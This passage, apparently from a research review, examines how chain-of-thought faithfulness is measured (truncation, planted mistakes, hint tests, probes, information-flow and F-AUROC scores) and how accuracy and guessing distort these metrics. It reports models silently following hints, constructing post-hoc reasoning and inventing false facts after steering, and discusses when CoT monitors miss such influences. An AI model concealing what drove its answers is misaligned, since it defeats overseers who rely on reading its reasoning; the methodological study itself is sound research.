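LogiQA's AOC is 13 times that of ARC (Easy), but the two are almost equal when divided by the available headroom. Only AQuA still stands out, and it is also the only task where reasoning raises accuracy substantially. The divided scores are rough. Rounding alone could put the value for ARC (Easy) anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.31, and no real model would reach the limit, because questions that are hard without reasoning tend to stay hard with it. Even so, the divided scores show that low AOCs on easy tasks need not mean that the model treats its reasoning differently there.

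The same shortage of headroom affects two other tests in the study. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave no accuracy gain, and rewording it left accuracy almost unchanged. Lanham and colleagues conclude that neither the extra computing time nor a hidden code in the wording explains why reasoning helps. But reasoning adds only 0.8 points on ARC (Easy), which leaves almost no gain to explain. Most of the evidence for the conclusion therefore comes from AQuA, where reasoning adds 15 points.

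### The claim that larger models reason less faithfully

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions whose answer changes between no reasoning and full reasoning. This share can be at most 2 − a − b. They tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model, and on six of those it did so more often than any other. They concluded that only models that are capable enough at a task, but not too capable, seem to produce faithful reasoning, and they suggested choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning matters.

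If accuracy rises from 70% to 90% both with and without reasoning, the maximum share of answers that reasoning can change falls from 60% to 20%. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain the decline in changed answers between the 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, even if both models use their reasoning in the same way.

A second experiment used addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, whose difficulty is easy to control. Answers changed less often in larger models and on easier problems, as the limit implies. These problems were not multiple choice, which creates a different distortion for weak models. Two wrong answers rarely match, so a model that fails both with and without reasoning changes its answer nearly every time and appears to depend completely on its reasoning.

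### Weak models that keep their answer

On multiple-choice questions, a weak model can also appear to ignore its reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. They report the match rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer stays the same, and count a high rate as unfaithful.

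In their tests, Pythia-DPO, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on human preferences, gave the same answer with and without reasoning to 99.6% of the ARC (Challenge) questions at 70 million parameters, although its accuracy was only 24%. The match rate was 16% at 1.4 billion parameters. For Llama 2, it rose from 67% at 7 billion parameters to 76% at 70 billion. The match rate therefore forms a V when plotted against model size, as in the earlier study, but its lowest point is near 1 billion parameters for Pythia-DPO instead of 13 billion.

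The left arm of the V comes from a bias toward particular letters. In the version of TruthfulQA that Bentham and colleagues downloaded, the correct answer is always "A", and the smallest Pythia-DPO model scored 100% without reasoning. When they shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%. The model nearly always kept its answer whatever reasoning it wrote, like the model in the earlier example that always answers "A". Bentham and colleagues could not check whether the small models in the earlier study had the same bias, because those models are not public.

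To correct for it, they ask each model the same questions twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and count how often it picks the same letter:

normalised match rate = match rate / share of questions with the same letter after shuffling

With this correction the V became much flatter, because the high scores of the weakest models dropped. A straight-line fit to accuracy explained 74% of the variance in the normalised scores, compared with 2.5% in the uncorrected scores. Bentham and colleagues doubt that accurate models are automatically less faithful, and caution against using changed answers as a measure of faithfulness at all.

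### What the correction builds in

Three idealised models show what the normalised score does on questions with four options.

| Model | Match rate | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |

When the options are shuffled, the always-correct model picks the same letter only one time in four, because the right answer moves. Dividing by 25% therefore quadruples its score. The correction lowers the one-letter model's score to that of the random guesser, as intended, but it also raises the scores of accurate models.

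The normalised score can be exactly proportional to accuracy even when the written reasoning has no influence on the answer. If a model knows a share k of the answers, with or without reasoning, and guesses the rest, its match rate is k + (1 − k)/4, which is also its accuracy under the guessing formula. After shuffling, it picks the same letter 25% of the time, whatever k is. Its normalised score is therefore four times its accuracy. Some of the rise in R² to 0.74 must come from this arithmetic.

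The low R² before the correction doesn't show that the original measure was independent of accuracy either, because a straight line can explain almost none of the variance in a strong V-shaped relation.

Bentham and colleagues do not list the normalising term for each model, but a related experiment allows a check. They asked each question without written reasoning and again with it, changing the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose the same option regardless of its position. By the argument above, this match rate should equal accuracy for a model that either knows an answer or guesses. The table gives the results for ARC (Challenge), with accuracies from the experiment with different orders.

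| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Match rate, same order | Match rate, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-DPO 70M | 26.2% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia-DPO 1B | 25.4% | 38.2% | 22.8% |
| Pythia-DPO 2.8B | 28.0% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.4% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.4% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

With different orders, the match rate is close to accuracy in every row. For Llama 2, the match rate is within five points of accuracy in 17 of 24 cases across all eight tasks. Over all models, accuracy explains 86% of the variance in match rate. The largest exceptions are on LogiQA and AQuA. On AQuA, the 70-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 38% with reasoning and 23% without, and a match rate of 24%, so the reasoning changed many of its answers.

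The results for the third family, FLAN-T5, are less reliable. In the original option order, three of its sizes have the same accuracy and the same match rate on ARC (Easy) to two decimal places, which suggests an error in the data.

### Unneeded reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

Even a perfect correction for guessing would leave disagreement about what an unchanged answer means. Suppose a model can add 264 and 964 immediately but writes out the steps anyway. Its answer stays the same wherever the steps are cut off. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists post-hoc reasoning as one of two kinds of unfaithfulness, and defines it as steps that are constructed afterwards to justify a predetermined answer and do not reflect how the model decided. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores an unchanged answer as 0, "unfaithful", and a changed one as 1. It acknowledges that this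 tests whether the reasoning was necessary, and that reasoning can score 1 and still contain logical errors.

Truncation can show that the answer was settled early, which is evidence for only one of the two parts of the definition in *FaithCoT-Bench*. It can't establish the other part, that the written steps misrepresent how the model settled the answer, because a model may do the same addition internally before writing it down. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues more generally that people draw stronger conclusions from studies of unfaithfulness than the results support.

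In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks a model cannot do in its head, rather than as a narrative of everything it computes. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. Models that needed written reasoning to use the clue almost always wrote enough for an automated monitor to detect its use. These results cover only cases where written reasoning is necessary, so they don't show how faithful it is in other cases.

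There is also evidence that unchanged answers and unfaithful reasoning occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly kept their answer on questions where they had a strong prior belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak. If so, treating unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning would misidentify the questions where it occurs.

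When the long chain of a newer reasoning model is cut short, the answer may also stay the same because the model had already worked it out. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut such chains to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length. Nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct with only a quarter of the reasoning, and some wrong answers became right. A model that finds the answer in the first quarter and then keeps checking it has used its reasoning, even though cutting the rest doesn't change the answer. Testing whether the model could have done without its reasoning requires removing all of it.

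*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared two measures across 56 combinations of models and benchmarks. One is the share of questions on which the model's internal evidence already favours its answer by the midpoint of the reasoning. The other is how closely the timing of this internal commitment matches when the answer appears in the text. The correlation between the two measures was 0.05. A model can settle on an answer early and also write it down early, in which case the two timings match.

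### Looking for the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two options each. AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the tasks, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most.

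They interpret the lower values as a sign that models work out these answers while writing. That is plausible on average, but a low AUROC can also mean that the model never works out the answer. On logical deduction, the smaller Gemma 2 model was 62% accurate both with and without reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.69. The larger one improved from 65% to 90% with reasoning, yet had a higher AUROC of 0.88.

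Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model was writing, which flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. Random directions of the same size flipped fewer, with rates that levelled off around 50%, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. After a successful push, models often invented false facts to support the new answer, or stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Such reasoning is unfaithful in a stronger sense than reasoning that is merely unneeded, because it is shaped to fit an answer that came from elsewhere. Because the push is artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without intervention.

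### Planted mistakes on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted mistakes in the reasoning of three models and let them continue. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, which itself affects the results. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted mistake |
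|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 16.8% |

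Mistakes misled Gemma and Llama more often on tasks where the model was less accurate. The kind of mistake also differed between tasks, but that doesn't explain the pattern. Wrong numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Among 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and the same kinds of mistake, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high because the automatic scoring misread some answers. When two people checked a random sample, the rate was 24% instead of 44%, still above the 15% for MMLU.

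The DeepSeek model is an exception to this pattern, as it was less accurate than Gemma on every task, but planted mistakes misled it much less often on two of the three. On GSM8K, they rarely misled either model, and at about the same rate. Jia and Mu attribute DeepSeek's resistance to the mistakes to reinforcement learning, which appears to have taught it to check its steps. Accuracy therefore does not limit the score on this test in the way that 2 − a − b limits the share of changed answers.

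In the original mistake test, a model that finds and corrects a planted mistake gets the same score as a model that ignores the text, because both keep their answers. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases with a language model as judge, but it classified between 4% and 89% of the unchanged answers as cases of ignoring the mistake, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of 500 cases, and their labels were closest to those the judge gave when its instructions required an explicit correction.

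Jia and Mu state that a model that ignores a planted mistake may still have described its computation faithfully. Their test measures how strongly the text constrains the answer. This matters for monitoring either way, because if the text doesn't influence the answer, a monitor that reads it may raise false alarms about harmless mistakes and miss whatever did determine the answer. Restricting an analysis to questions that require reasoning makes purely post-hoc text less likely, but *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the model may still use other computations that it doesn't write down.

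### Measuring the flow of information

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) say that a faithful chain of thought must have three properties. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer. It must be complete, meaning that the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. It must also be necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer.

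One measure of sufficiency is how uncertain a separate language model is about the answer when given only the reasoning. This measure is limited because chains of thought usually end by stating the answer, which any competent model can copy whether or not the earlier steps had any influence.

For the other two properties, they block the model's attention from the answer to either the prompt or the reasoning and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones, using the KL divergence:

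direct effect = KL(p(answer | prompt, reasoning) ‖ p(answer | reasoning))

necessity = KL(p(answer | prompt, reasoning) ‖ p(answer | prompt))

A low direct effect indicates that the reasoning is complete, and a high necessity score indicates that the model depends on its reasoning. Both measures work poorly when the model is almost certain of its answer, for example when there are two possible answers and it gives "A" a probability of 99.9% with its reasoning.

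| Probability of "A" without reasoning | Necessity score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 |

If the model is confident of "A" with or without its reasoning, the score is close to zero because of the ceiling effect. If it is confident of the other answer without its reasoning, the score has no upper limit. The last two rows show the same change of answer, but their scores differ by 4.6 because the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A few such cases can dominate an average.

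Jia and colleagues observed this kind of instability in a model they trained to repair code. The direct effect depended strongly on the model's certainty, and rose and fell irregularly as certainty changed. The necessity score also ranked two models in the wrong order on questions where a hint had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%, but the DeepSeek model had the higher necessity score.

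They therefore prefer a gradient-based measure. For every token, they compute how strongly a small change would affect the loss on the answer, then take the share of the total that falls on the reasoning (for necessity) or on the prompt (for the direct effect). These shares ranked the two models in the expected order and varied more smoothly with certainty. One likely reason is that near-certainty shrinks all the gradients by a common factor (1 − p when there are two possible answers), which cancels when one sum is divided by another. Saturation inside the model does not cancel this way. The sums also run over all tokens, so a longer chain of thought can receive a larger share just because it has more tokens.

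Gradient shares can differ between models of equal accuracy, which is an advantage over counting changed answers. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics either normally or with only the reasoning tokens contributing directly to the weight updates. Accuracy was about the same throughout, but the second model had a lower direct effect and higher necessity.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence between all the steps of a chain as well as its effect on the answer. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then divide the information that the model takes from earlier text into a part that comes from these supporting steps and a part that does not:

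unfaithfulness = information from outside the logical support / all information from earlier steps

If a model's final answer is supposed to follow from its third reasoning step, but the answer's probability also depends on an unrelated remark in the first step, that extra dependence counts as unfaithful. Across mathematical tasks and questions that require several facts, unfaithfulness at the final answer was consistently associated with greater uncertainty, but its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent.

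This measure avoids treating an accurate model as unfaithful merely because its answers stay the same, but it still requires some uncertainty about the answer. Reasoning cannot provide more information about an answer than the uncertainty that exists without it, which is 1 bit for a model equally likely to give either of two answers. For a model that gives one of them 99% of the time, the limit is 0.08 bits, and the unfaithful share at the answer becomes a ratio of two very small numbers.

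## Tests that insert a hint and look for a mention of it

With a hint test, researchers plant an influence on the answer themselves and check whether the written reasoning discloses it. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. They keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted one, and count how often the reasoning admits the hint's influence:

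mention rate = moved answers whose reasoning admits the hint / all moved answers

The mention rate is calculated only over questions where the hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one, and there may be few of these. If the hints are correct and the model already answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, at most 50 answers can change to the hinted one. Wrong hints avoid this problem, but few answers will change if the model ignores them. METR found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. If only 20 answers change and the reasoning mentions the hint in 8 of them, the mention rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 61%.

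A model that guesses at random will often switch to the hinted option by chance. On a question with four options, its answer without the hint differs from the hinted option three times out of four, and its answer with the hint matches that option a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 questions, about 188 answers would switch to the hinted option even if the model never read the hint.

### Accidental changes in the denominator

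Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint, and 60 answers change to the hinted option. Resampling without the hint would have changed 30 answers to the same options, so the hint caused only 30 of the 60 changes. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 24 of the 60 cases, the measured mention rate is 40%. If all 24 mentions come from the 30 cases where the hint caused the change, the true rate is 80%.

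Subtracting the 30 accidental cases from the denominator is not enough, because some of them may mention the hint too. A model can comment on the professor's opinion and then reach the same answer for other reasons. If none of the accidental cases mention the hint, the true rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. If half do, they account for 15 of the 24 mentions, and the true rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The number of answers the hint changed is also uncertain. If the figure of 30 comes from a single repeat of the questions, the 95% interval for that number is about 12 to 48.

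METR measured how common such changes are by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice, without hints, on 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, all 16 changes would have been attributed to them.

Anthropic researchers later corrected for guessing by assuming that accidental changes spread evenly over the options. METR objects that a model often rules out some options first. If it is left with two, it will pick the right one about half the time, and the correction will be too small.

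### Twelve models and twelve different denominators

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. It used six types of hint, which all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option for a given question. The hints were an appeal to a professor, an appeal to the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer key obtained without authorisation, a tag with the answer in the question's metadata, a description of the automatic grader, and a change in the order of the options.

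The influence rate is the share of hinted runs in which the answer moved to the hinted option. The table gives this rate and the mention rate for the four most and four least susceptible models. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether a run mentioned the hint.

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Influence rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 44.6% | 68.3% |
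| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 41.2% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 36.8% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 67.7% | 26.3% | 56.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72.4% | 24.9% | 60.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 22.4% | 39.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.8% | 20.2% | 73.1% |

Mention rates across all 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They don't form a proper ranking because each rate was calculated on a different set of cases. Qwen3.5-27B's rate comes from 1,308 moved answers and MiniMax-M2.5's from 554, and the two sets also differ in their questions and hints.

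The mix of hints alone can produce a large gap between two models' overall rates. On average, responses mentioned the hint's influence in 79.4% of cases for the unauthorised answer key, but only 53.9% for the professor. If two models both matched these averages, one with 200 answers moved by the answer key and 50 by the professor would have an overall rate of 74%. The other, with those numbers reversed, would have a rate of 59%.

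Accidental changes could also favour accurate models. If each model either always answers a question correctly or guesses evenly among the options, with a fresh guess each time, the guessing formula implies that OLMo-3-7B-Think guesses on 43% of the questions. About 200 of its 580 moved answers would then be accidental, compared with 57 of 899 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most accurate model. If both models mentioned the hint in 80% of the cases where it really changed the answer, and in none of the accidental ones, their measured rates would be 52% for OLMo and 75% for DeepSeek.

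This estimate is on the high side. Young set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so most guesses should stay the same if the question is run again. But adding any text to a prompt can change an answer when the model is nearly undecided, and Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell from the data how often that happened. Young found almost no relation between mention rates and model size (R² = 0.07). Mention rates are much more strongly related to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 12 models, and answer changes that had nothing to do with what the hint said may explain part of this relation.

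Seed-1.6-Flash and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have similar accuracy, but their mention rates are 41 points apart, which is too large a difference to dismiss. Correcting for accidental changes with the same pessimistic assumptions would raise the rates to about 56% and 97%, leaving the gap just as large. But it would be unwise to rank models only a few points apart, such as DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of question and hint that changed both models' answers. Young has published the answers, so others could make this comparison.

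### How the classifier changes the rate

The mention rate also depends on which classifier decides whether a chain of thought admits the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 answers that hints had changed, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A list of 38 keyword patterns gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases without a match raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which classified every case from scratch, gave 69.7%.

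| Hint | Moved answers | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The classifiers disagree most on the professor hint. In 883 cases, the keywords and panel counted an admission where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened only twice. A keyword match requires only that the reasoning refer to the professor, which a model may do while restating the prompt, whereas Sonnet was instructed to count an admission only if the answer depended on the hint. The keyword-based score is also near its ceiling, at 97.3%, so it can hardly distinguish between models on this hint.

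Accidental answer changes may contribute to the disagreement. If a model mentions the professor but changes its answer for an unrelated reason, a keyword search counts the case as an admission and a strict judge does not. The judge would be right that the answer didn't depend on the hint, but the case would still lower the model's mention rate when there was no influence to admit.

The choice of classifier can change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and panel and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.67. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

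The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The search is crude, but the gap is much larger than most differences between models.

An explanation that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily misleading. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness, since a short text has to leave out most of what a model computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given more compute at answer time, up to 90% in some settings. A low mention rate may therefore partly reflect a tight limit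 on length.

### Wrong hints, right answers and open questions

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, design their evaluation to make accidental changes unlikely. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model cannot reach the hinted answer by picking one of four letters. An answer counts as moved only if it changes from the correct answer to the exact wrong answer in the hint.

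One question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375. The hint gives an incorrect answer, 0.24609375. One model wrote the correct multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the hint's answer as the result without mentioning the hint. The model is unlikely to have matched all eight decimal places by accident.

Yu and colleagues used this design to evaluate a training method that rewards a model when shuffling its reasoning steps makes the original answer less probable. They trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and tested them with four types of hint on 27 sets of logic, mathematics and other puzzles. The table also includes a version trained only for correct answers and one with an extra reward for changing its answer when its reasoning is cut short.

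| Model | Mention rate | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Reward for correct answers | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Extra reward based on truncation | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| Extra reward based on shuffling | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Yu and colleagues suspected that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes accepted vague phrases, so they repeated the count with a stricter keyword test that required an explicit reference to the source of the hint. The model trained with shuffling still scored highest, at 26.0% compared with 13.3% for the next best, so its lead does not depend on the lenient judge.

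However, this model also had the highest sycophancy score, meaning it followed hints more often. Its mention rate is therefore based on a larger and probably different set of answers changed by hints. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a model follows the hint, multiplying it by the share of those cases without a mention gives a rough estimate of how often the model follows a hint silently. That rate is about 8% before training and 14% after training with the shuffling reward. The trained model mentions a larger share of the hints it follows, but it may also follow more hints without mentioning them.

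This design leaves few usable questions when the model is weak, because only questions the model answers correctly qualify. Those questions are also likely to be the easiest ones.

### Hints that require written reasoning

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so several studies since 2025 have made the hints hard to work out. METR published one in August 2025, with 131 hints of varying difficulty. One of the harder hints was a software log that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

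METR took the opposite approach to accidental changes from Yu and colleagues. Its clues pointed to the correct answer, and it used only mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was impractical. Ten failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since the exact 95% upper limit on its success rate is 26%. METR says that in some apparent cases of unfaithfulness, the model might actually have solved the problem.

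To find out which clues required reasoning, METR asked each model to solve the clue on its own and answer immediately. It classified a clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time and as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three types of clue METR had copied from an earlier Anthropic test were trivial for every model.

Under a strict criterion, which required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used a relaxed criterion, which a chain of thought could meet by showing every major step of working out the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed criterion. The relaxed score is so close to its ceiling that it cannot be used to rank the models on these clues.

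Models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unusually insistent prompt and kept only the clues that models then used regularly. METR had a good reason not to analyse only the few runs in which a model used a clue unprompted. A model may mostly use clues that it can work out without writing, or it may use clues mainly when it is also more likely to hide things. Either tendency would make those runs look less faithful than the model's usual behaviour. METR suspects that the insistent prompt made models mention the clues more often, which would make them look more faithful.

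Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also compared simple and complex hints in 2025, using Gemini models. In 2026, Dhoot repeated the comparison with 11 models from six families. A typical complex hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

Dhoot measured how often each model took the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was at most 5 points, or three of the 60 questions per model.

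The 60 questions were limited to those the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Without this filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to follow complex hints about twice as often, while its rate for simple hints hardly changed. So about half of the apparent effect of complex hints on that model came from questions it often couldn't answer, where it may have picked the hinted option by guessing.

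The score for complex hints may be low because models can't use such hints without showing their work, or because they ignore them. Dhoot says the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The experiment does show why researchers should report how often a model follows hints separately from how often it conceals them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was only average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most but followed them only moderately often.

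### Inserting words into the question

In a related test, researchers insert a word rather than a hint into the question and check whether the model's explanation of its answer mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran this test on 75 models from 13 families. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs and kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural, which left 20,000 insertions for each of three tasks.

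In one example, a text describes a man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the task is to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B assigned a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text leaves this open. After the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model assigned a probability of 93.8% to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".

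The original 2023 test counts how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for words that didn't change the answer.

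One way to combine them is the correlation between influence and mention. If k is the number of influential words divided by the number of other words,

correlation = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

A model that repeats everything no longer benefits, because its TPR and FPR are equal. But the correlation also depends on how often answers change. For a model with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, the correlation is 0.41 if half of all insertions change its answer, but 0.12 if only 1.4% do, as with Qwen2.5-72B on one task. The explanations are equally informative in both cases, but the model whose answers change less often gets a lower score.

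### What F-AUROC corrects

Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC to remove this dependence. They ask each model for explanations of five lengths, using instructions that range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one prompt with no length instruction. They plot TPR against FPR for each length, add the corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, connect the outermost points, and compute the area under the line.

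A single point with an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60% gives an area of 0.70. If longer explanations from the same model have an FPR of 50% and a TPR of 90%, the area rises to 0.76. The model gets credit for revealing more when asked for detail, and its score doesn't depend on which length the researcher chose. F-AUROC is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. It uses rates within each group of words, so the groups' relative sizes don't affect it.

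The number of influential words still affects the score's precision. On the task where 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, 20,000 insertions yield about 280 influential words, and the standard error of the TPR is up to 3 percentage points. The score also cannot fall below 0.5, so random errors push an uninformative model's score slightly above that value. This bias is about 0.01 with 280 words, but it would be larger in a small study.

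### Whether better models explain themselves more faithfully

All the measures in Siegel and colleagues' study rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC had the strongest relation to it. Within each family, larger models scored higher. The study tested whether the explanation reports what influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues' earlier claim that the largest models reason less faithfully came from testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

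The scoring formula alone doesn't explain the relation to accuracy. F-AUROC corrects for the imbalance between influential and other words. There is also no arithmetic limit like the one on changed answers in truncation tests, because a model with low accuracy could in principle mention exactly the words that changed its answers.

The result may still reflect why answers change rather than how honestly models report the reasons. When a weak model is almost undecided, any extra word can change its answer. The word did cause the change, since these experiments had no random sampling, but its meaning may have been irrelevant, and even a careful explanation would then have no reason to mention it. An accurate model should change its answer mainly when the word matters for the question. In one example, the question was whether a teacher who is warning her students wants them to enjoy a field trip.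 Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" made Qwen2.5-72B change its answer, and its explanation mentioned the word. Any sensible explanation would have mentioned it, whether or not the model had access to its own reasons.

Siegel and colleagues similarly argue that plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict for an accurate model on common-sense questions. The trend therefore supports only the conclusion that better models' explanations more often mention what changed the answer when it was a good reason to change it. It leaves open whether their explanations also mention bad reasons more often. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks in which a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information that its instructions tell it to ignore.

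## Scoring only the questions a model answers correctly

Several studies in the earlier sections kept only questions the model had answered correctly, including Jia and Mu's experiment with planted mistakes and Yu and colleagues' hint test. An explanation of an answer seems to have little value if the model guessed or misread the question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which searched for illogical jumps in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They dropped wrong solutions because faults in these are more likely to be ordinary mistakes than unfaithful reasoning.

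On multiple-choice questions, keeping only correct answers can leave mostly lucky guesses, as with the earlier model that had 28% accuracy on four options. When the answers are hard to guess, this filter removes failures, but the score then describes only the questions the model can answer.

### A test that also scores wrong answers

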